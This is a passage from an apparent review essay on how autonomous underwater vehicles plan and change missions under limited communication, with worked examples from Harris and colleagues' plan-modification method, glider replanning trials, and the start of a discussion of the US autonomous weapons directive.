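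More trials have followed, including the North Sea glider run and one by engineers at Memorial University in Newfoundland, described in *Adaptive AUV Mission Control System Tested in the Waters of Baffin Bay* (2024). At MBARI, Somers (2025), in *From Detection to Direction*, aimed to have a camera and an object detector aboard a long-range AUV guide its sampling of *Nanomia septata*, a jelly-like colonial animal. Somers says that having to program the vehicle's path in advance constrains exploration of the mid-depths, so the complaint of 2012 persisted at one of the institutes that had done most to address it. Marine Technology News' *AI is Boosting Operational Autonomy* (2025) likewise describes full operational autonomy as something the industry is still perfecting.

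Research groups have run the kind of trials the survey recommended, but these trials don't show that operators have adopted adaptive planning. None of these accounts gives the share of dives that now use it.

Operators also distrust vehicles they can reach by radio. In Maritime Journal's *Trust gap threatens rapid rise of uncrewed vessels, industry warns*, Chris Dyer of the energy company RWE Renewables says that operators do not yet trust uncrewed surface vessels. Losing contact under water makes the distrust worse, but it cannot be the only cause.

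### Explaining the plan in words

If operators distrust a planner because they cannot follow it, the software could describe what it is doing. Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues built such a system for a small inspection vehicle in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*. A planner's raw output is a list of start times, action names, location codes and durations, which is hard to understand without knowing the notation. Their program follows each action in the list as it starts and ends, and fills in sentence templates to tell the operator that the vehicle is moving from point 0 to point 10 and, later, that it has arrived.

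The more useful messages come when something goes wrong. A separate monitoring program reports the type of fault, its details and a risk level. In the worked example, the vehicle loses its position while mapping a structure. The planner cancels the mapping, sends the vehicle to points where it is likely to find its position again, and then resumes the unfinished goals. Later a leak interrupts the mission. The operator reads that the vehicle has cancelled its trip to the next point, then "A water leak issue has been detected with high risk level", and then that the software is devising another plan.

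Messages this short could go over even a poor acoustic link. With no link, operators could read the messages only after recovery, which may help them trust the next mission but not the current one.

The messages identify the action that stopped and the fault that stopped it, but not why the planner chose this new plan over others, which is what a wary operator would most want to know. The example is also easier than a long mission would be, because after the leak the vehicle surfaces, is repaired and carries on, while a vehicle alone in mid-ocean has nobody to repair it. Gavriilidis and colleagues had not yet tested whether the explanations help users understand the planner's decisions, so the case for them rests on the examples.

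### Kaeli's case for better perception

In *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*, Jeffrey Kaeli, an engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, argues that operators cannot trust a vehicle to react sensibly because it attaches no meaning to the data it records. He sees meaning and trust as reinforcing each other. The more an operator can tell the vehicle about what its data mean, the more the operator will trust its reactions, but the acoustic link limits how fast this can happen. Kaeli observes that automation in drones and airliner autopilots has helped more by sharpening the operator's perception than by replacing human oversight, and he would develop AUVs the same way.

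In one of Kaeli's methods, software sorts images into classes as the vehicle photographs the seabed, and sends the operator a few that best represent them. The operator decides what each class shows, such as rock for class 1 and sand for class 2, and the vehicle can then send a map made of class numbers. In one example, the software used five images to summarise 2,800. Identifying one of five classes takes three bits, so sending the class numbers for all 2,800 images would take about 28 seconds at 300 bits per second, not counting positions. A single uncompressed sonar image would take hours.

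*Online Summaries as a Framework for Perception* (2019) reports open-water missions in which an AUV summarised its depth measurements this way, partly to support planning during the mission. *Remote Awareness of Image Quality for Multiweek Shore-Launched AUV Surveys* (Bodenmann, Jones and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of keeping operators on shore informed about image quality while a vehicle is away for weeks.

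The approach needs some contact with operators, because without it Kaeli's vehicle falls back on classes that people stored before launch. His argument is strongest for a vehicle that stays near a ship or surfaces every day, and weakest for one under an ice shelf.

Kaeli's other method needs less communication. Software marks places in a sonar image that differ from their surroundings, then groups them and keeps only the kinds that are rare across the survey. On sonar data from the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, it picked out several places, including the wreckage. Many were rock formations, so a person still had to check them. Kaeli suggests letting the vehicle revisit a fixed number of these places on each track line. With ten lines, two returns per line and 15 minutes per return, the dive can run over by at most five hours. The operator doesn't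 know where the vehicle will turn back, but knows before launch the most time and battery the detours can use.

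## Changing an approved plan within set limits

Harris and colleagues apply a limit comparable to Kaeli's cap on detours, but to the whole mission. The software may add or drop surveys, but it must try to keep the estimated chance of finishing the mission above a threshold the operator chooses. The method is meant for vehicles that spend months at sea with almost no opportunity for anyone to intervene. They hope that staying close to the approved plan will address the worry about unpredictable behaviour that ranked first in Brito's survey.

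*Online Plan Modification for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Missions* (Harris and Dearden, 2013) compared a few handmade fixed plans with a plan that could change partway through the mission, depending on the battery and memory left. For every starting combination of battery and memory, the changeable plan had an expected reward at least as high as the best fixed plan, and for some combinations it was much higher. Because the vehicle could also choose not to change its plan, it was unlikely to do worse as long as its estimates of energy use were right.

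### Pieces prepared before launch

The mission is a network of survey areas joined by known routes. A scientist estimates in advance what the data from each area are worth. The battery cannot be recharged during the mission. The memory fills as the vehicle collects data and empties when the vehicle surfaces and transmits them by satellite. Data have value only once they reach the scientists, by satellite or when a ship recovers the vehicle, and an incomplete dataset has no value.

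Harris and colleagues model the uncertain battery use of each action, such as travelling between two areas or surveying one, as a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Before launch, an ordinary planning program uses the means to turn the first list of surveys into a fixed sequence of actions, which is the plan people approve.

The software then adds decision points to the sequence, which are the only places where the plan may change. It puts them after the actions whose energy use is least certain, because a battery reading is more informative about the rest of the mission after a long survey in unknown currents than after a routine ascent. For each decision point, it also prepares a short plan, called a fragment, for every survey area. Each fragment would complete that one survey from where the vehicle should be at that point.

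At sea, the software combines these fragments with the approved plan by following causal links, which record what each action provides for a later one. For example, transmitting the data from area B requires surveying B, which requires travelling there. To drop area B, the software deletes every action needed only for B. This can leave behind a trip from A to B and straight back, because the return leg puts the vehicle at A, where a later action requires it to be. The software therefore also deletes any group of actions that leaves the vehicle's situation unchanged, ignoring battery and memory.

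Adding a survey is harder. Suppose the plan goes from A to C, and a fragment takes the vehicle from A to survey B. The leg to C starts at A, but the vehicle is now at B. The software looks in the fragment for an action that returns the vehicle to A. If it finds none, it plans a short connecting piece, called a stitching plan, to take the vehicle from B back to A. The vehicle then travels from A to B, back to A and on to C, even if B is next to C. A planner starting afresh would send the vehicle straight from B to C.

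The software avoids some of these detours by checking, before it commits to a new survey, whether adding it at a later decision point would use fewer resources. In one of Harris and colleagues' examples, a detour that uses 100 units from the vehicle's present location uses only 20 from a later one.

Merging preserves the approved plan, including its mistakes. Harris and colleagues also tried merging on a standard planning puzzle about hikers, cars and tents. The initial plan began with nine steps that did little more than swap two tents, which served no purpose, and the merged plan kept most of those steps.

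In theory, people can read all the fragments before launch, though it would be tedious. For a mission of 60 actions and 20 possible surveys, decision points after a fifth of the actions give 12 × 20 = 240 fragments, and decision points after every action give 1,200. But there are more than a million ways to choose a set of surveys from 20, so people could read every fragment without having read every plan the vehicle might assemble. T-REX presented the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The vehicle also computes its stitching plans at sea, where nobody can read them. Harris and colleagues warn that creating fragments during the mission would make the vehicle less predictable, and computing a stitching plan does the same on a small scale.

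### Dropping a survey

After each action, the software estimates the chance that the battery will last. It adds up the mean needs of the remaining actions to get *M*. It also adds their variances, the squares of their standard deviations, and takes the square root of the total to get *S*. With *B* units left in the battery, the chance of finishing is

*P = Φ((B − M) / S)*

where *Φ(z)* is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below its mean plus *z* standard deviations. If the battery holds exactly the mean need, *z* is 0 and the chance is one half. If it holds one standard deviation more, *z* is 1. A normal quantity has a 34.1% chance of landing between its mean and one standard deviation above it, and adding that to the 50% below the mean gives 0.841. Harris and colleagues use this figure as their threshold, so the vehicle starts looking for surveys to drop when its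 battery no longer covers the mean need plus one standard deviation.

Suppose the remaining plan needs 70 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the battery holds 73. This is below the threshold of 75.7, and the chance of finishing is *Φ*(3 / 5.7), or about 0.70, so at the next decision point the software tries removing each survey in turn. Removing one with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 lowers the plan's mean to 60 and its standard deviation to about 5.3, which raises the chance of finishing to 0.99.

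The vehicle dropped a 10-unit survey although it was only 2.7 units short of the threshold. Splitting a large area into several small goals would let it drop less of the survey, but this helps only where a partial survey still has some value.

The operator can choose a different threshold. In the same example, a threshold of 0.95 requires 79.4 units and 0.99 requires 83.3. Raising the threshold makes the vehicle less likely to run out, but also makes it drop surveys it could probably have finished. Harris and colleagues apply the threshold to battery and memory separately, so if the two are independent, a plan that barely passes on both has about a 0.71 chance of having enough of each.

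Several removals may clear the threshold, and the software then picks the plan with the best score. For a mission that delivers all its data at recovery, the score is

*P² × R*

where *R* is the total value of the plan and *P* is the chance that both battery and memory suffice. Harris and colleagues square the chance to give safety more influence than reward.

The squaring can produce choices that a scientist would not expect. Suppose that memory is ample and the surveys in the example are worth 100 points in total. The 10-unit survey is worth 20 points, and another survey, with a mean of 4 units and a standard deviation of 1, is worth 10. Dropping the 4-unit survey leaves 90 points and a chance of 0.89, which passes the threshold and scores about 72. Dropping the 10-unit survey leaves 80 points and a chance of 0.99, which scores about 79, so the software drops the survey worth twice as much.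 Harris and colleagues describe the method as removing low-priority goals, but the choice also depends on how many units a survey uses, and someone who entered only the values might reasonably think they had ranked the surveys.

If no single removal reaches the threshold, the software makes the best one and repeats the process. In the extreme case, it removes every survey and aborts the mission.

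### Adding one

Once it has dealt with any shortage, the software looks for spare capacity. It considers a new survey if

*B > M + S + m*

where *m* is the mean need of the fragment for that survey. After the removal in the example, *B* is 73, *M* is 60 and *S* is 5.3, which leaves room for a survey with a mean need of up to 7.7 units. The survey just dropped is not a candidate at the same decision point.

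The merged plan must then pass the 0.841 threshold and score higher than the current plan. The table shows two possible additions:

| Plan | Mean need | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing with 73 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | 70 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| Without the 10-unit survey | 60 | 5.3 | 0.99 |
| With a 5-unit survey added | 65 | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| With a 7-unit survey added | 67 | 5.5 | 0.86 |

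Both added surveys pass the threshold but lower the chance of finishing. The 5-unit survey raises the score only if it adds at least about 14% to the plan's total value, and the 7-unit survey only if it adds at least about a third. The score is therefore a stricter test than the threshold in most cases.

Harris and colleagues state the rule inconsistently. In their description of the experiments, *S* is the standard deviation of the whole remaining plan, as above. In the formal version of the rule, they add the standard deviations of the separate actions, which always gives a larger number. If the remaining actions in the example have standard deviations of 3, 3, 2.5 and 2, the sum is 10.5 instead of 5.3, and the room for a new survey shrinks from 7.7 units to 2.5. Anyone who builds the method has to choose between the two versions.

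### What the simulations found

Harris and colleagues tested the method on four simulated missions among 20 survey areas. Two missions started with five surveys and two with ten, and the vehicle could add any of the others. They ran each mission with low, medium and high supplies of battery and memory, 50 times for each combination. They used the same random draws of energy use for the fixed plan and the modified plans.

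The vehicle finished successfully in 95.6% of runs with plan modification and 92.2% with the fixed plan. Most of the difference came from the runs with low supplies, where the success rate was 96.6% with plan modification and 83.5% with the fixed plan. When supplies were medium or high, plan modification earned 7.9% more reward than the fixed plan. When they were low, it earned 7.7% less, because the vehicle skipped surveys to get home.

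That loss looks worthwhile. The reward figures leave out runs in which either plan failed, so they omit the main benefit of caution. If a successful fixed plan earns 100 and a failed run earns nothing, the fixed plan averages 83.5 when supplies are low and the modified plan averages about 89. The modified plan averages more as long as a failed run earns less than about 43% of the usual reward, even without counting the risk to the vehicle.

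With medium and high supplies, the fixed plan succeeded in 96% and 97% of runs. Judging from the overall averages, plan modification succeeded in about 95% of runs at those levels. This small difference could be due to chance, but a vehicle that uses spare battery for extra surveys is likely to run short slightly more often.

The low-supply runs were probably short of memory more than battery. Harris and colleagues gave the vehicle enough battery for the mean need of the initial plan plus the sum of the standard deviations of all its actions, which is a very wide margin for a plan with dozens of actions. For memory they allowed only the mean size of the largest dataset plus one standard deviation. A dataset drawn from a normal distribution exceeds that about 16% of the time, close to the 16.5% of these runs in which the fixed plan failed. The gain in success rate from 83.5% to 96.6% is therefore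 good evidence that dropping surveys can save a mission, but weaker evidence about a vehicle running low on battery in a current.

A second experiment tested when the software should intervene. Harris and colleagues compared their rule with one that many engineers would try first, which drops a survey when the vehicle has used more supplies than expected and adds one when it has used less. Their own rule succeeded 5.5 percentage points more often when supplies were low and earned 10.5% more reward across all runs. The simpler rule dropped nearly as many surveys as it added and may have been adding surveys only to drop them again. It is based on past use rather than on whether the remaining supplies cover the remaining plan, so it can drop a survey even when the vehicle has plenty left.

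Harris and colleagues found no significant difference in success or reward between plans with decision points after a fifth of the actions and plans with one after every action. Rewards varied more between runs when every action had a decision point, and in one case the researchers suspected that the software was changing the plan too often. An operator can therefore use the smaller number and read about a fifth as many fragments.

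### Against planners that start afresh

If the plan has to change anyway, the vehicle could discard it and compute a new one. Harris and colleagues compared the two approaches on a plan with 66 actions and 16 surveys. They used the same planning program for replanning that had produced the original plan, and stopped it after two minutes. When testing additions, they gave the vehicle between the mean battery need and two standard deviations more. When testing a removal, they gave it up to two standard deviations less. The table shows how often each approach found a workable plan:

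| Change to the plan | Plan modification | Replanning from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Add a survey on the existing route | 84.6% | 62.1% |
| Add a survey off the route | 61.5% | 98.2% |
| Remove a survey | 46.2% | 85.2% |

Plan modification did better than replanning only when the new survey lay along the vehicle's route. Its weaker result for removing a survey matters most, because failure in that case can strand the vehicle. Deleting one survey saves little more than the resources that survey and its detour would have used, while replanning can also reorder the whole route. If one deletion did not save enough, the complete method would delete another survey, so the vehicle might lose two survey areas where replanning would have lost one.

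Replanning times were far less predictable than plan modification times. When removing a survey, replanning had a standard deviation of nearly 44 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds for plan modification, mostly because the planner often reached the two-minute limit. Replanning was 18 seconds slower on average, but only 0.13 seconds slower among successful runs.

Reducing onboard computing matters less than it may seem for a vehicle that is away for months. Harris and colleagues want to save the battery that computing uses, but the longest average time they recorded for all the onboard computing in a mission was about five minutes, on a laptop. Even an hour of computing on a slower processor would be acceptable. The better argument for modifying a plan, especially for a cautious operator, is that the result resembles the plan people approved. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work that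 measures how far a repaired plan departs from the original, but they report no such measure for their own method, only the number of surveys it adds and drops.

They also compared the surveys their method chose with those chosen by OPTIC, a planner built for problems with more goals than the vehicle can achieve. OPTIC could not solve the missions with 20 areas, so they used five smaller missions, each with five compulsory surveys and five optional ones. They removed the uncertainty about energy use and let their method change the plan only once, at the start, without dropping anything. Each method had to add the best surveys it could.

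OPTIC's plans earned 3.26% more reward and used 2.59% less battery than those from plan modification, which reached 93.2% of OPTIC's reward per unit of battery. Plan modification found a plan in every case, while OPTIC failed to find one within its one-hour limit in 10% of cases. Adding one survey at a time evidently produces plans nearly as good as those from a broader search, at least in small problems without uncertainty. The comparison does not measure how well the method chooses what to give up.

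### Who sets the values

Once software can drop surveys from the approved sequence, the values assigned to the surveys largely determine which ones the vehicle will make. These values express the intent that the order of a script used to express. Harris and colleagues assume that a scientist sets them before launch and that they reflect any preference for one dataset over another.

Other people's choices also affect the score. The vehicle's owner cares about the threshold because it sets how much risk the vehicle takes. Engineers chose to square the chance of finishing. The vehicle also earns a reward for ending the mission with battery left, and more if it ends at the agreed recovery point, because a ship has to change its route to collect it from anywhere else. A scientist who doubles the value of every survey without changing those rewards makes the recovery point half as important relative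 to the surveys, perhaps without meaning to.

Operators could catch some of these surprises before launch by running the software on shore with several invented shortages and checking which surveys it drops. If the scientist objects to the result, either the values or the formula is wrong. Reviewing the dropped surveys is easier than judging whether an area should be worth 20 points, and the test needs only a laptop.

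Such a rehearsal does not help when the values assigned to areas go out of date. The software responds to battery and memory, but it would not raise an area's value if the vehicle found something interesting in an adjacent area.

### Calm assumptions

Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best with many independent surveys. Many real surveys depend on one another. Measurements upstream and downstream of a plume, for example, may be very useful together but of little use alone, and the software could drop one and keep the other. An operator can combine the two into a single goal, but the vehicle must then keep both or drop both.

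The arithmetic also assumes that each action's energy use is independent of the others', so that overruns on some actions tend to cancel out savings on others. Currents, cold water and barnacles on the hull can make every action use more energy at once. After dropping the 10-unit survey in the example, the vehicle estimates its chance of finishing at 0.99. If a stronger current makes every action use 15% more energy, the mean need is 69 units, not 60, and the real chance is about 0.74.

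The software reads the battery after each action, so it eventually detects the shortage. But it keeps its old energy estimates for the remaining actions, so it would have to drop surveys repeatedly as the shortage grows. Updating the estimates from recent use would help and would not require a different planner.

Harris and colleagues assume open water, where the vehicle can always surface and wait for recovery. Under an ice shelf, where such an abort may have caused the loss of Southampton's Autosub2, the battery would always need enough charge for the trip back to open water.

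Their model also has no opponent. Each action has a small chance of failure, which does not depend on whether anyone is looking for the vehicle. The model treats surfacing to transmit as an ordinary action that uses some battery and frees some memory, so surfacing more often can become worthwhile when memory is short. For a naval vehicle trying to hide, this could be the worst response, and operators would need to rule it out with a constraint.

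### Spending the reserve

Opportunistic planning starts with a cautious plan and adds goals when the vehicle has used fewer resources than the plan allowed for. *Opportunistic Planning in Autonomous Underwater Missions* (Cashmore, Fox and colleagues, 2018) applies it to underwater vehicles. In earlier versions that Harris and colleagues review, the extra goals are branches attached to the main plan, and the vehicle takes a branch only if its condition is met. The vehicle never drops anything from the main plan, so to avoid running out of resources, that plan is made with a very high level of confidence that they will last.

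How much of the reserve this releases depends on when the vehicle checks. Suppose a mission needs 70 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the vehicle leaves with 79.4 units to be 95% sure of finishing. Halfway through, if all has gone as expected, it has 44.4 units left and needs an average of 35 more. Less uncertainty remains, so 41.6 units are now enough for 95% confidence, and the vehicle can use 2.8 units for something extra. If it waits until three-quarters of the way through, it can use 4.7. The reserve therefore becomes available mostly near the end, when few areas may be within reach.

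This promise is easier to understand for people who need every approved survey, since the vehicle does the whole plan and perhaps more. But it gives them no choice about what to lose if the battery falls short. Harris and colleagues object mainly that a threshold of 0.95 makes the vehicle pass up many surveys it could have completed, on deployments that are expensive and rare. Their own method can accept a lower threshold because it can still cut back the plan.

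Neither approach has been used much at sea. Harris and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, since tests on a physical vehicle were outside the project's scope. Hawes later worked on the North Sea gliders described by Darvariu and colleagues, but the gliders' software plans a route to a given destination and does not choose among surveys.

The closest example of operational use comes from the oil and gas industry. In *Opportunistic (Re)planning for Long-Term Deep-Ocean Inspection*, Tosello, Cimatti and colleagues (2024) describe a planning system for Hydrone-R, an inspection vehicle built by the Italian contractor Saipem. The vehicle plans its own mission under limited resources and adapts when something goes wrong or an opportunity such as a new inspection point turns up. They report that it is deployed on a real field in Norway, which they offer as evidence that the industry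 accepts it.

Unified Planning's *Underwater inspection* sets out the same planning problem for users of a software library. The aims it lists include taking opportunities that rigid plans miss and helping to validate missions that people have written. A planner used for validation would check a script on shore without changing anything at sea, which might suit the operators who trust planners least.

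The Norwegian deployment is limited evidence about vehicles that are alone for weeks. Industry acceptance doesn't show how often the vehicle changed its plan or whether its operators agreed with the changes. Upstream's *Evolution of a subsea hybrid*, written while Hydrone was still in development, quotes Saipem's Paolo Bonel, also a co-author of the Tosello et al. article, as saying "This is not an AUV". He means that it is closer to a remotely operated vehicle with some autonomy, which sometimes swims freely and sometimes works on a tether that lets a person step in.

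## Replanning when contact returns

The planner can stay on a ship or, as one specialist in Brito's survey preferred, on shore. The vehicle can then follow an ordinary script while submerged and receive a new one at each contact. Glider teams have taken this design furthest because their vehicles already surface every few hours.

### Monterey Bay, 2006

In August 2006, ten gliders sampled a 22 by 40 km area just northwest of Monterey Bay, where cold water wells up in summer. Leonard, Paley and colleagues (2010) describe in *Coordinated Control of an Underwater Glider Fleet in an Adaptive Ocean Sampling* how their software kept six of them, all Slocum gliders, spread out around closed tracks for 24 days.

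The spacing mattered because neighbouring measurements largely repeat each other. The team modelled the correlation between two readings *d* kilometres and *t* days apart as

*exp(−d/22 − t/2.2)*

Two readings taken 11 km and 1.1 days apart have a correlation of about 0.37. When a current pushes two gliders together, the correlation between their readings is close to 1, so the second glider's readings add little information.

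The planner ran on a computer at Princeton University. Each Slocum surfaced about every three hours, at a different time from the others, and called a server at Woods Hole by satellite phone. After a call, the software predicted where and when every glider would next surface, and planned new waypoints for all of them from those points. If a current slowed one glider, the software could send it on a short cut inside its track and its neighbour on a wider path, to keep the gap between them. The predictions were rough, and one in ten missed the surfacing point by more than 2 km, over half the distance a glider covers in three hours at the software's assumed speed of 0.32 metres per second.

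People chose the pattern, and the software kept the gliders to it. The scientists, working from their own institutions, discussed and voted on changes through a website. They used 14 patterns in the 24 days, some for less than a day and one for just over four. When a northward current strengthened, they reversed the direction of travel round the tracks. They could also test a pattern first against currents forecast by three ocean models, which took two to five hours. When they feared a current would carry one glider out of the area, two of the forecasts suggested it would be fine, and it stayed on its track. Darvariu and colleagues count the 14 patterns as interventions by human pilots, but the team had designed the system to leave the choice of pattern to people.

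Replanning could not overcome the strongest currents. The other four gliders, called Sprays, patrolled the edge of the area under an experienced pilot. In early August they met a current that the ocean models had not predicted, and they could at best hold their position against it. The whole team discussed what to do but found no answer before the current weakened.

Leonard and colleagues kept the planner on shore partly because specialised software aboard the gliders would have needed substantial sea trials. They say the disadvantage of planning on shore is the need for regular contact. But contact also exposed faults, including a leak in one glider, which the team took out of the water and later put back. On 21 August they ended automatic control because they suspected that all the Slocums might leak. A vehicle submerged for weeks could not have reported a leak in time for anyone to act.

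### Scott Reef, 2015

In March and April 2015, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Woods Hole tested a planner on a Slocum glider at Scott Reef, off western Australia. Timmons gives a first-hand account in *Reactive Model-based Programming of Mobile Scouts*. The operators divided the reef into 500-metre squares, then marked and ranked the places of interest in each. They could add time limits, such as a deadline for visiting a place. The planner chose the order of the visits and wrote a script for the glider to run. The glider could receive new orders only at the surface, about every 30 minutes, and the planner wrote a new script each time.

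This planning was almost certainly done on the research ship, although press accounts place it in the vehicle. MIT News' *MIT engineers hand "cognitive" control to underwater robots* quotes Brian Williams, the system's principal developer, who wanted to show that vehicles could replan "alone, without human support". Coley writes in *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* that the AUV revises its plan at each satellite contact. But the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *2017 Technical Development Progress Update*, one of the project's own documents, calls the planner a decision support system. Operators used it to plan the observations between surfacings, and it then generated scripts for the glider. Neither Timmons nor the Keck Institute gives the computer's location, but each update needed the latest schedules of the other vehicles, which came from their operators.

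Those schedules kept the glider out of the way of the other vehicles, of which there were up to four in the water. The planner used each schedule to bar the glider from certain squares at certain times. If another vehicle ran late, the glider stayed longer where it was, according to MIT News, but it could learn of the delay only at the surface. A glider moving at 0.3 metres per second covers about 540 metres in 30 minutes, so an outdated script could take it into a neighbouring square but not much further. On a three-hour dive, as in Monterey Bay, it could have ended up six squares away.

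The planner handled risk through what the Keck Institute calls chance constraints, which are limits that operators set on the probability of a bad outcome such as hitting the reef. Leonard and colleagues put a glider's position error at 10 to 20% of the distance it has travelled under water. As a rough example, suppose the error towards the reef follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10% of that distance. After 540 metres the standard deviation is 54 metres, so keeping the chance of a collision below 1% takes a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or about 126 metres. A dive twice as long needs twice the margin, so the planner had to decide when to surface and how close to pass together.

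The margin is wrong if the assumed error is wrong. Williams told Coley that "vehicle plans are only as good as the model" that people supply.

The team reports a week of autonomous operation and, to its knowledge, the first use of a glider inside a reef. It did not run a pilot's scripts over the same reef for comparison. In a later trial in the Santa Barbara Basin in September 2016, the glider reached 13 of 18 places within their time windows, in currents of up to 80% of its own speed. The Keck Institute does not say whether the planner dropped the other five or the glider failed to reach them.

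*Preliminary Deployment of a Risk-aware Goal-directed Executive on Autonomous Underwater Glider*, by Timmons, Vaquero, Williams and Camilli, is probably the fullest technical account behind the news reports. It appears in a 2016 contents list from ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. The Keck Institute lists a 2016 workshop paper by the same four people under a slightly different title.

### The North Sea, 2025

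Darvariu and colleagues' North Sea gliders needed less human attention. A server replanned the route at each surfacing, every three or four hours, while the glider floated for five to ten minutes and sent its data. The software simulated thousands of dives through the forecast currents and picked one of five or seven headings relative to the goal. Pilots had approved the depth and dive angle settings beforehand, but nobody regularly checked each new route. Darvariu and colleagues think it isn't feasible for pilots to monitor every surfacing over months, and estimate that manual piloting accounts for about 18% of a campaign's cost.

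The gain over steering straight for the goal was modest, with paths 9.55% shorter in one field deployment. The three months of operation combine deployments of 42, 27 and 22 days. Two of the gliders worked near a wind farm and shipping lanes, where the team drew a safety boundary around each survey area. If a glider drifted outside it, the software dropped the planned route and sent the glider towards the centre, though this correction also had to wait until the glider surfaced.

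### An order in 100 bits

A person could also change the mission while the vehicle is submerged, if the order is short enough for the link. *NemeSys* (Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a small AUV built for this purpose at the University of Florida. The vehicle is meant to receive orders through a magnetoelectric antenna, which sends very-low-frequency signals through water. The paper gives the link's limits as 36 kilobits per second and 730 metres.

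Their order is a bitmap. Four bits encode a pattern, such as a circle, a spiral or a back-and-forth search, and up to six eight-bit fields set values such as speed, depth and the spacing between lanes. Padding brings these 52 bits to 56, and an error-correcting code that can repair two wrong bits brings them to 72. Markers at either end bring the packet to 100 bits. Software on the vehicle expands the order into waypoints.

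Abdullah and colleagues set a limit of one millisecond for sending an order. Their link cannot meet it, since 100 bits take 2.8 milliseconds at 36 kilobits per second, but nobody would notice the difference. The small packet matters more on a long acoustic link, where sending 100 bits at 300 bits per second would take a third of a second.

The published delays and memory use all come from simulation:

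| Measure | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Decoding an order | 0.027 milliseconds |
| Replanning, per waypoint | 15 to 46 milliseconds |
| Replanning a square with 4 waypoints | 26 milliseconds |
| Replanning a circle with 36 waypoints | up to 1.62 seconds |
| Peak memory | 13.2 MB |

Abdullah and colleagues claim a total delay below 50 milliseconds, but that is true only per waypoint, and they measured it on an Intel i7 computer with 16 GB of memory, not on the vehicle's Raspberry Pi. A delay ten times longer would still do no harm to a survey, and 13.2 MB is small enough for almost any onboard computer.

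The physical tests were simpler. In a tank 1.5 metres deep, the vehicle hovered and followed a series of new target depths to within 3 cm. It received these orders as ordinary software messages. In freshwater springs it ran patterns, including a rectangle, from a script stored aboard, which stood in for an outside order. None of these tests used the magnetoelectric link, so they show that the vehicle can act on a short order but not that it can receive one over that link.

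The format also limits what an operator can request, because none of the eight patterns that Abdullah and colleagues list has a field for a location. An operator can order a wider search but not a search of area D. A 730-metre link also requires a person or buoy nearby. NemeSys would suit an inspection beside a ship better than a mission lasting several weeks.

### When no new script arrives

Replanning at each contact appeals to cautious operators because a person can read the complete script before each dive. Few people would read every script, though, because a glider that surfaces every three hours needs eight reviews a day and a fleet of ten needs eighty, each during the few minutes at the surface. In Monterey Bay people reviewed the patterns, and in the North Sea they approved the goals and a range of settings. Longer gaps between contacts would leave time for a proper review, but the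 vehicle would then follow each script for longer.

Contact also risks exposing a vehicle that must stay hidden. Eight surfacings a day of five to ten minutes each total 40 to 80 minutes at the surface. This matters little to an oceanographer, who has to get the data back anyway, but it may be too long for a naval vehicle.

Contact can fail. In Darvariu and colleagues' early deployments, about 89% of instruction transfers succeeded, with a marked drop in bad weather. After a failure, the glider follows the last instructions it received, so they send several waypoints beyond the next dive, enough for about a day. A missed transfer then doesn't interrupt the mission, but the glider steers by an old forecast for that day.

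An expiry time in the script would set in advance how long the vehicle may keep following it. If no new script has arrived by then, the vehicle stops the survey and takes a fallback action, such as going to a holding point. A simple version of this limit ended Autosub2's test dive on the wrong script.

The difficulty is choosing the limit. Suppose that a glider surfaces every three hours, that each transfer fails 11% of the time, and that failures are independent. The table shows how often a limit would expire merely through bad luck, and how far a current of 0.3 metres per second could have carried the glider by then:

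| Limit expires after | Chance after any good contact | Age of the script | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missed contact | 1 in 9 | 3 hours | 3 km |
| 2 missed contacts | 1 in 83 | 6 hours | 6 km |
| 3 missed contacts | 1 in 750 | 9 hours | 10 km |

In open water, a limit of two or three failed contacts would be reached more often than the table suggests, because storms last longer than three hours and cause several failures in a row. It would mostly be reached in weather when nobody could recover the glider.

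A single time limit for the whole script is probably too crude, because its parts go out of date at different rates. A ranking of survey areas may stay valid for weeks, while permission to occupy a square at Scott Reef lasts only until the next vehicle is due. If the script contains only the route, a glider delayed by a current may still be in the square after its time is up. With a time limit on that square, the glider would leave and could then continue with the rest of the script.

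The fallback has to suit the vehicle's situation. A naval vehicle's plan may require silence, and a limit that makes it surface and transmit after every missed contact would break that silence. It could instead go to a quiet waiting area or continue with the parts of the mission its commander had approved for a longer period.

A time limit on each script would also help the operators. When a transfer fails, they may not know whether the vehicle is following the old script or the new one. If both scripts end at the same holding point and the operators know when each expires, they know where and when to look for the vehicle. After the later expiry, they could also assign its area to another vehicle without having heard from the first. This is safe only if the first vehicle is still working, and it may be silent because it has broken down.

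## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the two designs

A survey vehicle that follows an outdated script may lose data or be lost itself, but an armed one may attack a ship that the vehicle's commander no longer wants to attack. The main policy on such weapons for US forces is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies on land, at sea and in the air and has no separate rules for undersea vehicles.

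The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, such as the survey vehicles Autosub and Dorado. It also excludes mines but doesn't address vehicles that lay them. It matters to this comparison for vehicles that carry a weapon such as a torpedo and spend days or weeks out of contact.

### The edition in force

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the new edition grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, called it "not a major policy change" in the same report. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. According to Lawfare, the old text was so unclear that some department leaders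 treated its review process as a barrier to building such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees that the policy did not change radically, and considers it an inadequate response to the accountability problems these weapons raise.

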